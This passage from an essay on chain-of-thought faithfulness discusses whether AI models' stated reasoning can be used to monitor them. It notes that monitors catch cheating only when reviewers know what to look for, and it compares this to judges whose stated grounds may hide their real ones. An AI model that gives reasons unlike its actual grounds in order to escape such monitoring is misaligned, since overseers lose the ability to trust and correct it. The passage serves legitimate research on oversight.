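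Barez and colleagues still recommend chains of thought for monitoring, so their disagreement with Baker and colleagues is smaller than their title suggests. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the reviewer knows what to look for. A monitor for cheating needs only text that predicts cheating, but nobody would have thought to set up a monitor for beards. An unsuspected influence will be found only if the stated reasons include every important factor, or if someone happens to vary the right fact.

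Prediction also matters for judges. A lawyer can learn the sentence in a finished case without reading the opinion, but he may use the opinion to predict the next sentence. If the judge's stated ground was her actual one, his predictions should be about equally accurate for defendants with and without beards. If she actually based the sentence on the defendant's beard, he will tend to expect too short a sentence for bearded clients or too long a sentence for others. Hase and Potts built their training method for models on this kind of test. Researchers could test judges in the same way by giving lawyers an opinion and asking them what the judge would do if the case file were slightly different.
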